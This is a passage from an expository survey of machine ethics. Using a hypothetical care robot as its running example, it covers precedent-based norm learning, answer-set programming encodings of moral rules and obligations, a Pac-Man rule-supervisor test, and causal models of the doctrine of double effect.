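4. The reason model specifies what each decision adds, which is a set of rankings between reasons. Many people can therefore contribute to one body of norms, each responding to particular circumstances, without anyone having a complete theory.
5. People can make simple decisions and explain them even when they cannot state general principles.
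6. A machine can therefore acquire norms by recording such decisions and keeping its own decisions consistent with them.

Suppose one parent lets a daughter stay up on a school night because her grandmother is visiting. Their robot childminder records that the visit outranks the school night. If the son asks to stay up when the grandmother visits on another school night, the robot has to let him, although neither parent wrote a rule about bedtimes. If the son has a fever, the robot may send him to bed, and the other parent can confirm or correct this decision.

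The fourth premise is the most attractive part of the argument. With ten factors on each side, there are 2¹⁰ × 2¹⁰ pairs of opposing reasons, or about a million. Nobody could rank them all by hand, but decisions only need to cover the conflicts that arise. However, the order of the decisions matters. If the other parent would have sent the daughter to bed, the household's rule about grandmothers depends on which parent answered first.

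The last step also assumes that somebody has already turned each situation into factors and specified which side each factor favours. Truth-Teller's builders did the same kind of work for their taxonomies. Twenty factors are much easier to write down than a million rankings, but people still have to supply the moral vocabulary before the machine can learn anything from them.

### Deciding what a word covers

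A further problem is that many words in that vocabulary have the open texture that McLaren found in ethical principles. *The Dynamics of Open Texture* (Kendrick, 2023) starts with a classic example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A rule against vehicles in the park plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars.

Horty treats the application of such a word as a dispute with two sides, so the reason model can govern it. Suppose a patient is drowsy but can explain what the medicine does, and a nurse judges the patient competent because of the explanation. That decision ranks the explanation above drowsiness. If the next drowsy patient can also explain the medicine, the robot must judge that patient competent too, unless a further factor weighs against it, such as the patient giving a different answer a minute later. The nurse's decision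 therefore settles how "competent" applies in some new cases without defining it. SIROCCO's extensional definitions also gave principles meaning through decided cases, but they only suggested when a principle was relevant.

Competence is what lawyers call an intermediate factor. It depends on basic facts about the patient and affects what the robot should do. Bench-Capon has argued that intermediate factors play no role in how precedents constrain later decisions. Canavotto and Horty disagree in *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*. They have built a version of the reason model with several layers between basic facts and final issues. These layers seem useful for a care robot. A nurse could decide whether a patient is competent without also deciding what to do about a refusal, and the robot could reuse that decision when the patient refuses a bath.

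The basic facts have open texture too, since people can disagree about who is drowsy or what counts as an explanation. The method still helps if people agree more about drowsiness than about competence, which they probably do.

### An agent that revises its ranking after criticism

In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) apply a related idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. They give the agent a ranked set of reasons and use it to block some actions before the agent chooses among the rest. Engineers call such a filter a shield. Baum and colleagues use it instead of adding a reward for good behaviour, which they argue would assume that the moral quality of an action is a quantity and would still leave the agent's actions without an explicit justification.

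The example is a small grid in which an agent carries a package across a narrow bridge. People wander around and sometimes fall into the water, and the agent can push someone in by walking onto an occupied part of the bridge. Under the two rules it knows, the agent must wait if a person is on the bridge and must rescue a person who is drowning. In the hard case, one person is drowning and another is standing on the bridge between the agent and the drowning person.

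1. The program checks whether any next move satisfies both rules. None does, because the agent can start the rescue only by moving towards the bridge.
2. The agent has no ranking between the rules, so it picks one at random. Suppose it picks the rule about waiting.
3. The shield blocks the move towards the bridge. The agent chooses one of the other moves and stands still.
4. A "moral judge", which can be a person or another program, reports that the agent should have rescued the drowning person, and gives the drowning as the reason.
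5. The agent adds the rule about drowning if it lacks it, and ranks it above the rule it acted on. In the next such conflict, it goes to the rescue.

Baum and colleagues drew on Canavotto and Horty's proposal for this update, and the feedback similarly consists of a verdict about one situation and a reason for it. They argue that people naturally criticize in this way, which would support the fifth premise above.

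The agent attaches each rule to a single fact, whereas the reason model ranks sets of factors. Two weak reasons can therefore outweigh a strong one in the reason model, but in this agent only if somebody adds a fact that combines them. The agent also learns only from criticism. If it picks the rescue at random, the judge doesn't object and the agent records nothing, so it may let the next person drown. Recording approved decisions as precedents would fix this.

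An agent that starts with no reasons also has to do something wrong before it learns its first one. This is acceptable on a grid but not on a hospital ward, where someone would have to train the robot in simulation or give it some reasons to start with. Baum and colleagues left evaluating their design to future work. For a first implementation, they planned to generate the feedback automatically, for instance from a hand-written ranking. Such a test could show that the agent can recover an existing ranking, but not that it can learn one from people who have never written theirs down.

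### When precedents contradict each other

People who give feedback on single cases will sometimes disagree, and Baum and colleagues leave this problem open. The problem is also serious for the reason model, which in its original form assumes that the stored decisions are consistent. Suppose a night nurse who has never heard of Case A faces a refusal exactly like Case C. In this new case, Case D, the nurse has the robot report the refusal and gives the mild harm as the reason. The case base now ranks competence above mild harm because of Case A, and the reverse because of Case D.

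If the program required every new decision to leave the case base consistent, it could not decide anything, including cases about baths or bedtimes, because no addition can remove the existing contradiction. Horty suggested the weaker requirement that a decision must not introduce a new contradiction, and Canavotto worked it out in detail.

Under this requirement, the robot may decide another case like C either way, since both rankings are already in the case base. But if the next patient is competent and informed, and missing the dose does mild harm, the robot could tell the nurse only by ranking mild harm above competence and information together. The night nurse never did that, because the patient in Case D was not known to be informed. Case A established the opposite ranking. Only telling the nurse would add a new contradiction, so the robot must respect the patient's refusal, even though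 the precedents conflict.

Canavotto proves that this requirement always leaves at least one permissible decision and never requires two opposite ones. To check it with 100 precedents on each side, the program needs at most 300 comparisons, instead of having to examine a million pairs of reasons.

Where both decisions remain permissible, Canavotto suggests preferring the one that conflicts with fewer precedents and has at least as many supporting it. In another case like C, the count is tied, with one precedent on each side. Even without a tie, counting seems a poor guide if one person can create ten precedents by making the same questionable decision on ten nights.

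Courts usually settle conflicts between precedents by authority and date. Di Florio and colleagues add both to a formal model and illustrate it with the courts of England and Wales, where the Supreme Court binds the Court of Appeal and so on down to the county courts. A precedent loses its force if a court with the power to do so overrules it, or if the court that decided it did not know of a binding precedent, which lawyers call a decision *per incuriam*.

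If a hospital's ethics committee had decided Case A, the program could set aside the night nurse's decision as one made in ignorance of A, but only if A was binding on that decision. Under the result model, A was not binding, because the patient in A was informed. *Rule-based Classifier Models* (2025) extends this line of work by storing the rule behind each precedent as well as its facts. The program would need those rules to apply the reason model instead. A hospital's chain of authority could resolve such conflicts internally, but two hospitals with different moral traditions have no higher authority in common to resolve conflicts between them.

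A program can also handle inconsistent precedents statistically. In *The Result Model under Inconsistent Knowledge*, Morello, Ciabattoni and Gray treat each applicable precedent as uncertain evidence, learn its reliability from data, and produce a decision with a confidence score. In law, the outcomes of real cases can provide the data. For moral decisions, someone would first have to judge which outcomes were right. The precedents would also no longer bind the program, since enough opposing evidence could outweigh any of them.

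### Whether moral decisions should follow earlier ones

Judges have reasons to follow even a mistaken precedent. People may have signed contracts or made plans because of it, and a lower court has no authority to replace it. Moral judgment does not seem to work this way. If it was wrong to respect the refusal in Case A, that mistake is no reason to respect the refusal in Case C. Consistency does not rule out such mistakes, because a case base full of callous decisions can be consistent.

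The objection seems right about a person thinking through a moral question alone. But several people with different values have authority over a robot on a ward, and patients and staff need to know what it will do. A patient whose refusal it overrides can fairly ask why it respected the same refusal from someone in the next room. Horty defends precedent as a sensible way, though not the only one, for a community to combine its members' priorities into a shared ranking. Fairness and predictability are moral considerations too, and they can justify following a ranking that some of the staff think slightly wrong, though not one that is badly wrong.

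The better reply is that precedents can bind the robot without binding the staff in charge of it. Like the lowest court, the robot could not overrule any decision, but the staff could overrule one as soon as they recognised a mistake. The robot would follow precedent because its builders do not trust it to judge when a human decision was wrong, which seems a reasonable policy for a machine that matches lists of factors.

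Deleting a mistaken precedent is not enough to correct the mistake, however. Suppose the robot respects the refusal in Case C because of Case A, and stores C as a new precedent with competence as the reason. C now contains the same ranking as A, so if the staff later delete A, the ranking remains in C and in every other decision that the robot based on A. The builders could prevent this by storing only decisions that people made, or by recording which precedents forced each of the robot's decisions, so that the staff can withdraw a precedent together with the decisions it forced.

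## Moral rules with exceptions in answer-set programs

A hospital could avoid disputes over precedents by writing the robot's rules in advance, but exceptions are awkward to write in ordinary logic. If the robot must respect a competent patient's refusal "unless missing the dose does serious harm", it cannot apply the rule until someone proves that the harm is not serious. Each additional exception requires another proof. ASP avoids this with default negation, written "not p", which holds when the program cannot derive p.

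### A program for the refused dose

Three rules are enough for the running example.

```
respect    :- refuses, competent, not overridden.
overridden :- serious_harm.
tell_nurse :- overridden.
```

The conclusion, or head, is to the left of ":-" and the conditions, or body, are to the right. Under the first rule, the robot respects the refusal if the patient refuses, the patient is competent, and the program cannot derive that anything overrides the refusal. A head without a body is a fact, such as "competent."

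A program may derive one statement because it cannot derive another, so "not" needs an exact definition. Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz gave one in 1988 with the stable-model semantics, which defines an answer set as a guessed set of statements that passes a check.

1. Guess a set of conclusions.
2. Delete every rule that contains "not p" for some p in the guess.
3. Delete the "not" conditions from the remaining rules. The result, called the reduct, contains no default negation.
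4. Start with the facts and apply the rules of the reduct until nothing new appears. This gives the least model, the smallest set that satisfies the reduct.
5. If the least model is the same as the guess, the guess is an answer set.

The table applies this to several guesses. Both cases include the facts "refuses" and "competent", and Case B adds "serious_harm".

| Case | Guess, besides the facts | First rule | Least model, besides the facts | Answer set? |
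|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | respect | stays | respect | yes |
| A | nothing | stays | respect | no |
| A | overridden, tell_nurse | goes | nothing | no |
| B | respect | stays | respect, overridden, tell_nurse | no |
| B | overridden, tell_nurse | goes | overridden, tell_nurse | yes |

The third guess fails because it contains an override that no rule supports. In Case B, one extra fact makes the program withdraw "respect". Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic because a new premise can remove an old conclusion, which never happens in classical logic.

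The program also settles Case C, which the result model left open. Its output is to respect the refusal, because no rule depends on whether the patient is informed. A written rule applies to every combination of facts, including those its author never considered. If the staff decide that a misled patient's refusal should not count, they can add "overridden :- misled." without changing the other rules.

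If nobody has recorded how serious the harm is, the program treats it as not serious, because under the closed-world assumption whatever a program cannot derive is false. ASP also has strong negation, written "-p", which holds only when the program can derive that p is false. When nothing is known about p, "not p" holds but "-p" does not. The builders could write a more cautious program with strong negation.

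```
respect    :- refuses, competent, -serious_harm.
tell_nurse :- refuses, not -serious_harm.
```

Now the robot respects a refusal only if it can derive that the harm is not serious, and it goes to the nurse when in doubt. For competent patients, the two programs agree whenever somebody has recorded the harm. When nobody has, the first program risks the patient's health and the second risks their autonomy. The choice between the two kinds of negation is therefore partly moral, which a reader could easily miss.

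### Rules that block each other

Suppose the author knows that competence is a reason to respect a refusal and that serious harm is a reason to tell the nurse, but does not specify which matters more.

```
respect    :- competent, not tell_nurse.
tell_nurse :- serious_harm, not respect.
```

In Case B, a guess that contains only "respect" deletes the second rule, and the first rule then produces "respect". A guess that contains only "tell_nurse" succeeds in the same way. A guess that contains both fails because it deletes both rules, so nothing is produced. A guess that contains neither fails because both rules remain and produce both decisions. The program therefore has two answer sets, one for each decision.

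The number of answer sets depends on how the programmer writes the conflict. Wright, in *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, considers a minor who has killed someone, where one law requires punishing killers and another forbids punishing minors.

- If the rules are "punish killers unless they are minors" and "do not punish minors unless they are killers", each blocks the other and the single answer set contains no verdict.
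- If each rule has its own exception and nobody has specified when it applies, the program derives both verdicts. This is a contradiction, so there is no answer set.
- If each rule gives way only to the opposite verdict, there are two answer sets.

A program can have two answer sets even when the robot does not face a moral dilemma, meaning a situation where every option is wrong. The people who decided Case B knew that the robot should tell the nurse, and the program has two answer sets only because it leaves out a priority they believe in. A program could also have two answer sets with nothing missing. If two patients had equal claims to the last dose of a medicine, for example, either choice would be permissible. Because a true dilemma could produce the same output, the builders can only tell these situations apart by asking the staff whether they would accept either outcome, and whether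 the robot would then owe something to the person who lost out.

An ordinary answer set does not record such a debt. If it contains "tell_nurse", nothing in it shows that the robot had a reason to do otherwise. Wright improves on this by giving each rule a named qualification, so that the answer set shows which rule gave way. The program then also has an answer set in which both rules give way and the case gets no ruling. Wright removes it with an integrity constraint, a rule without a head that eliminates every answer set in which its body holds. Here, the body holds in those without a ruling.

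Wright draws the argument for insisting on a ruling from Kant, who held that duties cannot conflict. This seems false to Wright as a description of the law. One law may require drivers to stop at stop signs and another may forbid them to stop in front of military bases, and the two conflict once a local agency puts a stop sign in front of a base. Wright therefore reads Kant's claim as a demand that lawmakers remove such conflicts. Skeptical reasoning, which accepts only what appears in every answer set, would never determine whether to punish the minor. Wright prefers credulous reasoning, which commits to exactly one answer set, and wants a legitimate public authority to settle the conflict and qualify the rules.

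In Wright's other example, a shooting meets the legal definitions of both murder and self-defence. The program has one answer set that forbids the shooting and one that permits it. Criminal law settled this conflict long ago, so Wright adds self-defence as an exception to the murder rule, which leaves only the answer set that permits the shooting. The rule also keeps a general exception for defences that nobody has considered yet.

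This procedure suits a court, which can take time to decide, but a robot at a bedside needs an answer at once. If it acts on whichever answer set the solver finds first, its choice is arbitrary. Calling a nurse is one of the two disputed options here, so it can't serve as a neutral fallback.

Builders can check for some of these gaps before they use the robot. *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2025) uses a policy language by Gelfond and Lobo, in which a policy is "consistent" if its program has an answer set in every state of the environment, and "categorical" if the program always has exactly one. The two rules above are consistent but not categorical. Requiring a categorical policy would expose each missing priority, but it might also make policy writers invent priorities where they think either choice is fine.

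### Kant, Constant and the murderer at the door

A program can also contain an implicit priority, as in Ganascia's three programs about lying. On the usual reading, Kant held that you must tell the truth even to a murderer who asks where your friend is hiding. Constant replied that you owe the truth only to people who deserve it. In *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics*, Ganascia (2007) encoded both positions and an Aristotelian one, and ran them in a solver.

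In the Aristotelian program, an action is unjust if its worst consequence is worse than the worst consequence of an alternative. In the example, telling the truth leads to a murder. The program treats lying and murder as worse than anything they have not been shown to be better than. Neither has been shown to be better than the other, so the program treats each as worse than the other. As a result, half the answer sets contain telling the truth and the other half contain lying. If the programmer adds a line stating that a lie is better than a murder, only the answer sets with the lie remain. Ganascia acknowledges that nothing within the program justifies this added line.

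The Kantian program removes the ranking of consequences and tests the maxim, the rule on which a person acts.

1. If "I" adopt a maxim of lying when somebody asks me a question, every other person adopts it too.
2. Nobody can trust a person whose maxim is to lie.
3. In an ideal world, there is at least one person whom others can trust.
4. An integrity constraint eliminates every answer set without an ideal world.

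A maxim of lying therefore rules itself out, and "I" must tell the truth. If only Peter lies, the only result is that Peter is no longer trusted. As printed, the third rule derives an ideal world from a lack of trust in somebody, which is the opposite of Ganascia's description and presumably a misprint.

Constant's program makes it a principle to tell the truth, or to lie if the listener does not deserve the truth. A listener does not deserve the truth if telling it has a consequence worse than lying. Every answer set contains the lie, and Ganascia points out that nobody had to state that lying is better than denouncing a friend. But the program still needs some ranking. If it uses the same defaults as the Aristotelian program, murder counts as worse than lying, and lying also counts as worse than murder. The program then chooses the lie because Constant's rule tests only the first comparison.

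The programs also represent speech differently. The Kantian program records who answers a question but not who asked it, whereas Constant's program records both. Ganascia's explanation is that speech is a public act for Kant and an act of communication between people for Constant. A program that does not represent the listener cannot express the maxim "lie to murderers". If everyone adopted that maxim, murderers would stop trusting others, but other people would not have to.

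Ganascia (2007), in *Modeling Ethical Rules of Lying with Answer Set Programming*, claims that such encodings clarify the assumptions of ethical theories and let a solver derive their consequences. The comparison above supports the first claim quite well, but the derived consequences are only as good as the encoding. In *Rightful Machines*, Wright objects that Kant defended a legal duty of truthfulness in official declarations, such as testimony, and not an absolute ethical duty to tell the truth. If so, Ganascia's program tests a position that Kant did not take in that essay, and a solver could not detect this error.

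Ganascia also had to specify by hand that telling the truth leads to a murder. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia address this gap with a model of causation in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*.

### Obligations that an agent can break

An integrity constraint is too strict for most obligations. If builders wrote "respect the refusal" as a constraint and the robot could not comply, the program would have no answer set, so it would give no guidance when something had gone wrong. Standard Deontic Logic, the best-known logic of obligation, has a related problem, because two conflicting obligations make everything obligatory.

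*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) uses weak constraints instead. An answer set may break a weak constraint, but it incurs a penalty for doing so, and the solver looks for the answer sets with the lowest penalty. In the paper's notation, the care robot's two obligations could look like this.

```
:~ -obligatory(respect), refuses.         [1:2]
:~ -obligatory(tell_nurse), serious_harm. [1:3]
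:- do(respect), do(tell_nurse).
```

The first line penalizes an answer set if the patient refuses and respecting the refusal is not obligatory. The brackets contain the penalty's weight and level. The last line is an ordinary integrity constraint, because the robot cannot do both.

A common set of rules then generates candidate answers that specify, for each action, whether it is obligatory, whether it is forbidden and whether the agent does it. These rules exclude any candidate in which an action is both obligatory and forbidden, or obligatory but not done. They also add a penalty of 1 at level 1 for each obligation or prohibition, to prevent needless ones. In Case B, the robot cannot have both the duty to tell the nurse and the duty to respect the refusal. Dropping the first adds a penalty of 1 at level 3, and dropping the second adds a penalty of 1 at level 2. The solver minimises penalties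 at the highest level first, so the robot tells the nurse.

Weights and levels express different moral views. Because the solver compares lower levels only to break ties, one serious harm counts as worse than any number of refusals in this program. If both obligations were on the same level, with weights of 1 and 3, three refusals would count as much as one serious harm. Hatschka and colleagues give a procedure for deriving the levels from a list of which obligations are more important, but people still have to supply that list.

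Weak constraints can also represent a contrary-to-duty obligation, which arises when somebody violates another obligation. In a standard example, a cottage must not have a fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. Cottages by the sea are an exception and may have a fence of any colour. An inland cottage with a white fence meets the second obligation but still violates the first.

The same distinction applies to the care robot. In the three-rule program, serious harm is an exception, so the robot breaks no duty when it tells the nurse. The staff might instead think that overriding a competent patient always wrongs the patient somewhat, even when it is the best option, and that the robot should at least explain itself. They could express this with another weak constraint.

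```
:~ -do(respect), -obligatory(explain). [1:2]
```

This penalizes an answer set in which the robot fails to respect the refusal and has no obligation to explain. It partly addresses the earlier complaint about dilemmas, because the overridden duty now has a consequence.

Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, propose a simpler encoding, in which obligations are integrity constraints that lapse when somebody violates them. They apply it to a puzzle by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours, and if he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them. Jones does not go. Standard Deontic Logic implies both that he ought to tell them and that he ought not to. In the ASP version, the duty to go lapses once the program includes the fact that Jones does not go, and in the only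 remaining answer set, he does not tell them he is coming.

Gupta and colleagues warn against writing the duty as a rule that derives "Jones goes" whenever there is no evidence that he does not. The program would then conclude that he goes because he ought to go. A constraint avoids this because it can reject answer sets but cannot add conclusions to them.

Their encoding is shorter than the one with weak constraints, but it seems less suitable for choosing actions. If Jones has not decided yet, the program allows both the world in which he goes and tells his neighbours and the world in which he does neither. It does not rank the first higher, although he has a duty to go, whereas weak constraints could penalize staying at home. Gupta and colleagues can reduce the problem by listing specific excuses. In their longer example, the duty to return a borrowed car lapses if the car is wrecked,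 and the duty to return it by noon lapses if the borrower is sick.

### A test in Pac-Man

Hatschka and colleagues tested their method on the video game Pac-Man, in which the player normally scores points by eating ghosts. A "vegan" Pac-Man may not eat the blue ghost or the orange one, and a "vegetarian" Pac-Man may eat only the orange ghost. After 250 training games, a reinforcement-learning agent played while a supervisor filtered out moves that broke the rules. The researchers compared their supervisor with Neufeld and colleagues' earlier one, which used a different logic. Each supervisor handled 1,000 games.

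| Rules | Supervisor | Games won | Blue ghosts eaten | Orange ghosts eaten | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | earlier | 90.7% | 23 | 20 | 10.1 s |
| Vegan | ASP | 91.2% | 13 | 18 | 6.7 s |
| Vegetarian | earlier | 94.0% | 10 | 790 | 9.8 s |
| Vegetarian | ASP | 90.6% | 1 | 788 | 6.5 s |

The ASP supervisor was faster and allowed fewer violations. Under the vegetarian rules, it also won fewer games, probably because it loses when the only alternative is eating the blue ghost. The two supervisors differ in both their logic and their encoding of the rules, so the results do not show that weak constraints caused the improvement.

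A third set of rules let Pac-Man eat orange ghosts once he had eaten any ghost, and required him to stop for one move after each. He ate 45 ghosts in 1,000 games, and the program took no longer.

The test also showed that even a simple norm can take a lot of work to encode. Eating the blue ghost is not itself a move that a player can choose, so the researchers had to translate "Do not eat the blue ghost" into bans on particular moves for particular positions of the ghosts. They name large programs as a main limitation, and add that obligations to maintain a condition, such as keeping a child dry, are cumbersome to encode. A duty to keep a patient from harm is an obligation of this kind.

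### Judging actions by several principles

Weak constraints handle every obligation through a single system of penalties. In 2016, Nicolas Cointe, Grégory Bonnet and Olivier Boissier published an ASP model that instead separates the steps of an ethical judgment. The agent first forms beliefs about the situation and works out which actions it desires and which are possible. It then uses moral rules and values to determine which actions are moral. Next, it applies ethical principles that combine these assessments. For example, a principle may accept an action only if it is possible, moral and desired. The agent then uses a ranking of the principles to select the rightful action.

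The agent can judge others in the same way, using its own values or, if it knows them, theirs. A care robot could therefore conclude that another hospital's robot acted wrongly by the care robot's standards but rightly by the other hospital's. This seems useful where no shared authority can resolve the difference, though it does not show which standards are better.

Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, object that the model is qualitative. It allows several moral valuations but no degrees of desire, capability or rightfulness, and they think its ethical principles need more precise definitions. For the care robot, this means somebody would have to divide harms into named grades by hand. That may be better than false precision, as long as the grades are fine enough for the robot's decisions.

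### What the computation costs

The solver's work depends on the kind of question. The table covers programs without variables and without "or" in the head of a rule.

| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Is this set an answer set? | polynomial time |
| Does the program have an answer set? | NP-complete |
| Does a conclusion appear in at least one answer set? | NP-complete |
| Does it appear in every answer set? | coNP-complete |
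| Does it appear in a cheapest answer set, given weak constraints? | Δ₂ᵖ-complete |

For an NP-complete problem, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. For the coNP-complete question, a computer can quickly check a counterexample. The last class covers problems that a computer could solve quickly if it could get instant answers to a series of NP questions. Allowing "or" in rule heads can make the problems harder, because even checking a guess may then be difficult.

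These are worst cases. The program for the refused dose is much easier to solve because no conclusion in it depends on its own absence. It therefore has exactly one answer set, which a solver can compute in polynomial time. The search becomes hard when rules block each other. Twenty independent pairs of such rules produce about a million (2²⁰) answer sets, so an author who settles moral conflicts in advance also reduces the solver's work. Yang, Wu and Ji (2026), in *A Four-Valued Normative Intermediate Representation for ASP-Oriented Compliance Reasoning*, find a similar division in checking compliance with technical standards. In their language, evaluation takes polynomial time when the evidence is fixed, but some questions about how incomplete evidence could be completed are NP-hard or coNP-hard.

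Real programs also contain variables, so that one rule can cover every patient. Most solvers first ground the program, which means replacing the variables with constants in every possible way. A rule with v variables and c constants for each can have c^v ground versions. For example, a rule that mentions a patient, a medicine, a nurse and a minute of the day has 14.4 million versions if there are 20 patients, 50 medicines, 10 nurses and 1,440 minutes. Good grounders leave out versions whose conditions can never hold, such as those about medicines that a patient does not take. Builders can also use hours instead of minutes, which reduces the number to 240,000. The system that Gupta and colleagues use, s(CASP), avoids grounding by working backwards from a query, so it considers only the rules relevant to that query.

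## Causation, intention and responsibility in answer-set programs

The program for the refused dose takes "serious_harm" as a given fact, so a person has to work out the effects of missing the dose beforehand. Ganascia's programs about lying have the same limitation. In 2015, Berreby and colleagues tried to make the program do this work. Their solver first uses a description of the world that contains no moral terms to derive what an action causes and prevents, then applies moral rules to the result.

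### Why a list of verdicts is not moral reasoning

A hospital could give its robot a table that marks every available action as permissible or impermissible. The robot could not judge an action missing from the table, and its only reason for a verdict would be that the table contains it. Berreby and colleagues complain that many programs in computational ethics are little better. They call the answers "atomic" because the programmer has attached the verdict directly to the action, with no intermediate steps to examine.

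Their main example is a 2007 program by Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya about the trolley problem. A train is about to kill five workmen. In the switch case, an agent can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the agent can stop the train by pushing an onlooker off a bridge into its path, which will kill the onlooker. Most people accept diverting the train but reject pushing the onlooker. Pereira and Saptawijaya represented the difference with rules like these.

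```
end(save_men, ni_kill(N)) :- turn_side, kill(N).
end(save_men, i_kill(N))  :- human(X), stop_train(X), kill(N).
```

Here "i_kill" means intentional killing and "ni_kill" means unintentional killing, and another rule excludes every solution with an intentional killing. The solver reaches the usual verdicts, but only because the programmer has already decided which killing is intentional. The conditions "human(X), stop_train(X), kill(N)" don't distinguish a deliberate killing from an accident. Each variation on the problem also needs a new program.

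Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, describe two shortcuts that programmers take when they have no model of causation. In the trolley problem, the first shortcut is to write the death as a direct effect of pulling the lever, which makes pulling a lever morally equivalent to shooting someone. The second is to compare the world before and after the action and attribute every difference to the agent. If a hitman shoots one of the people on the tracks before the train changes course, the agent who pulled the lever gets the blame for that death.

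### A description without moral terms

Berreby and colleagues use a simplified event calculus, which divides time into whole steps. Fluents are facts that can change, such as where the train is. Events are either actions, which an agent performs, or automatic events, which occur when their preconditions hold. The main rules, slightly simplified, are as follows.

```
holds(F, T+1) :- occurs(E, T), effect(E, F).
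holds(F, T+1) :- holds(F, T), not clipped(F, T), not non_inertial(F).
occurs(E, T)  :- automatic(E), possible(E, T), not overtaken(E, T).
```

An event's effects hold at the next step. After that, a fluent persists until an event ends ("clips") it, so the programmer does not have to list what each event leaves unchanged. The train's position is an exception, because the train stays on each section of track for only one step. An automatic event occurs unless another event with priority overtakes it, as a crash overtakes the train's normal movement.

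In the trolley program, the five workmen are on section 4 of the main track and one person is on section 3 of the side track. Throwing the switch changes where the train is, and pushing changes where the onlooker is, but neither action has a death as a direct effect. When the train and some people are on the same section, a crash automatically occurs, which kills them and stops the train. The same description includes both actions, so one program can be used to judge both.

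### Causing and preventing

Berreby and colleagues reject the obvious definition of a cause, as something without which the outcome would not have happened, because of a familiar counterexample. Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, but Billy was ready to throw his own rock if she had not. Suzy's throw clearly caused the bottle to shatter, even though the bottle would have shattered without it.

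Their program instead follows the chain of what actually happened, and Billy's rock is not part of that chain. A fluent is a consequence of an event that started it, an event is a consequence of the fluents that were its preconditions, and consequences of consequences count too.

Prevention is harder because it concerns something that did not happen. Event E1 prevents event E2 if three conditions hold.

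1. E1 ends a fluent that E2 needed, either directly or further back in the chain leading to E2.
2. All the other preconditions of E2 hold.
3. E2 never occurs.

Because of condition 2, a nurse gets no credit for preventing an overdose by locking a cupboard that was already empty.

### The doctrine of double effect

Blass and Forbus explained their two restaurant bomb dilemmas with a simple form of the doctrine of double effect. The full doctrine has four conditions. Berreby and colleagues encode these using an account of rights, in which an event is undesirable if it takes away something a person has a right to, such as life.

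| Condition | What the doctrine requires | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the act | The act is good or neutral in itself | The act's direct effects do not make it undesirable |
| Means and end | The bad effect is not the means to the good one | No undesirable event that the act causes goes on to cause a desirable event or prevent an undesirable one |
| Right intention | The agent intends only the good effect | The same rules as for means and end |
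| Proportionality | The good effect is at least as great as the bad one | The bad event does not involve more people than the good one |

For the trolley cases, the important rule is this one.

```
impermissible(A) :- consequence(A, E1), undesirable(E1),
                    prevents(E1, E2), undesirable(E2).
```

The solver simulates each action step by step.

| Time | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
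| 0 | The agent throws the switch | The agent pushes the onlooker onto section 2 of the main track |
| 1 | The train enters the side track | The train reaches section 1 |
| 2 | It reaches section 1 of the side track | It reaches section 2, hits the onlooker and stops |
| 3 | It reaches section 2 of the side track | |
| 4 | It reaches section 3 and hits one person | |

Pushing the onlooker and throwing the switch both pass the test on the nature of the act, since moving a person or a train violates no right in this model. Both also pass on proportionality, because one person dies and five survive. The push fails the means-and-end condition, which makes an action impermissible if one undesirable event prevents another. On the footbridge, the crash with the onlooker stops the train at section 2 and so prevents the crash with the five at section 4. In the switch case, throwing the switch prevents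 the crash with the five, and the crash on the side track plays no part in preventing it, so the only answer set contains the switch. If the modeller swaps the numbers of people on the two tracks, the switch fails on proportionality.

The printed program has flaws that these two cases do not expose. It compares good and bad events in pairs instead of adding them up, so three separate crashes that each kill one person would count as proportionate to saving two people. Two of its four means-and-end rules are meant for plans in which the agent prevents something good to achieve a benefit, but they can never apply because they require the good event both to have been prevented and to have had consequences of its own. The program would miss such a plan unless the modeller also described the missing good as a harm.

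### Changing the theory and keeping the facts

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, divide the program into four modules.

1. The action model simulates what happens and records which events occur and which fluents hold at each step.
2. The causal model uses this record to work out what caused what.
3. The theory of the good determines which events are good or bad, and by how much.
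4. The theory of the right uses the causal record, and usually the values of events, to classify actions as permissible or impermissible.

The action and causal models contain no ethics, so the modeller can replace either ethical theory without changing them. Berreby and colleagues demonstrate this with the example of a doctor who can give one of three experimental treatments to 100 patients. With the treatment called Gamma, 30 of the cured patients survive only because they receive organs from the 30 who die.

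The researchers tried two theories of the good. In one, the good is helpfulness, so a cure counts in favour of the treatment, a death counts against it, and an unchanged patient counts neither way. In the other, the good is respect for the right to life, and any event that affects people without killing them counts in favour. The last two columns show the resulting totals.

| Treatment | Cured | Died | Unchanged | Helpfulness | Right to life |
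|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | −5 | 60 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The framework includes eight theories of the right, which permit the following treatments.

| Theory of the right | Good = helpfulness | Good = right to life |
|---|---|---|
| No purely harmful actions | all | all |
| Least bad worst consequence | Alpha | Alpha |
| Benefits at least equal costs | Beta, Gamma | all |
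| Act utilitarianism | Gamma | Alpha |
| Rule utilitarianism | all | all |
| Code of conduct against killing | none | none |
| Kant's formula of the end in itself | none | none |
| Double effect | Beta | Alpha, Beta |

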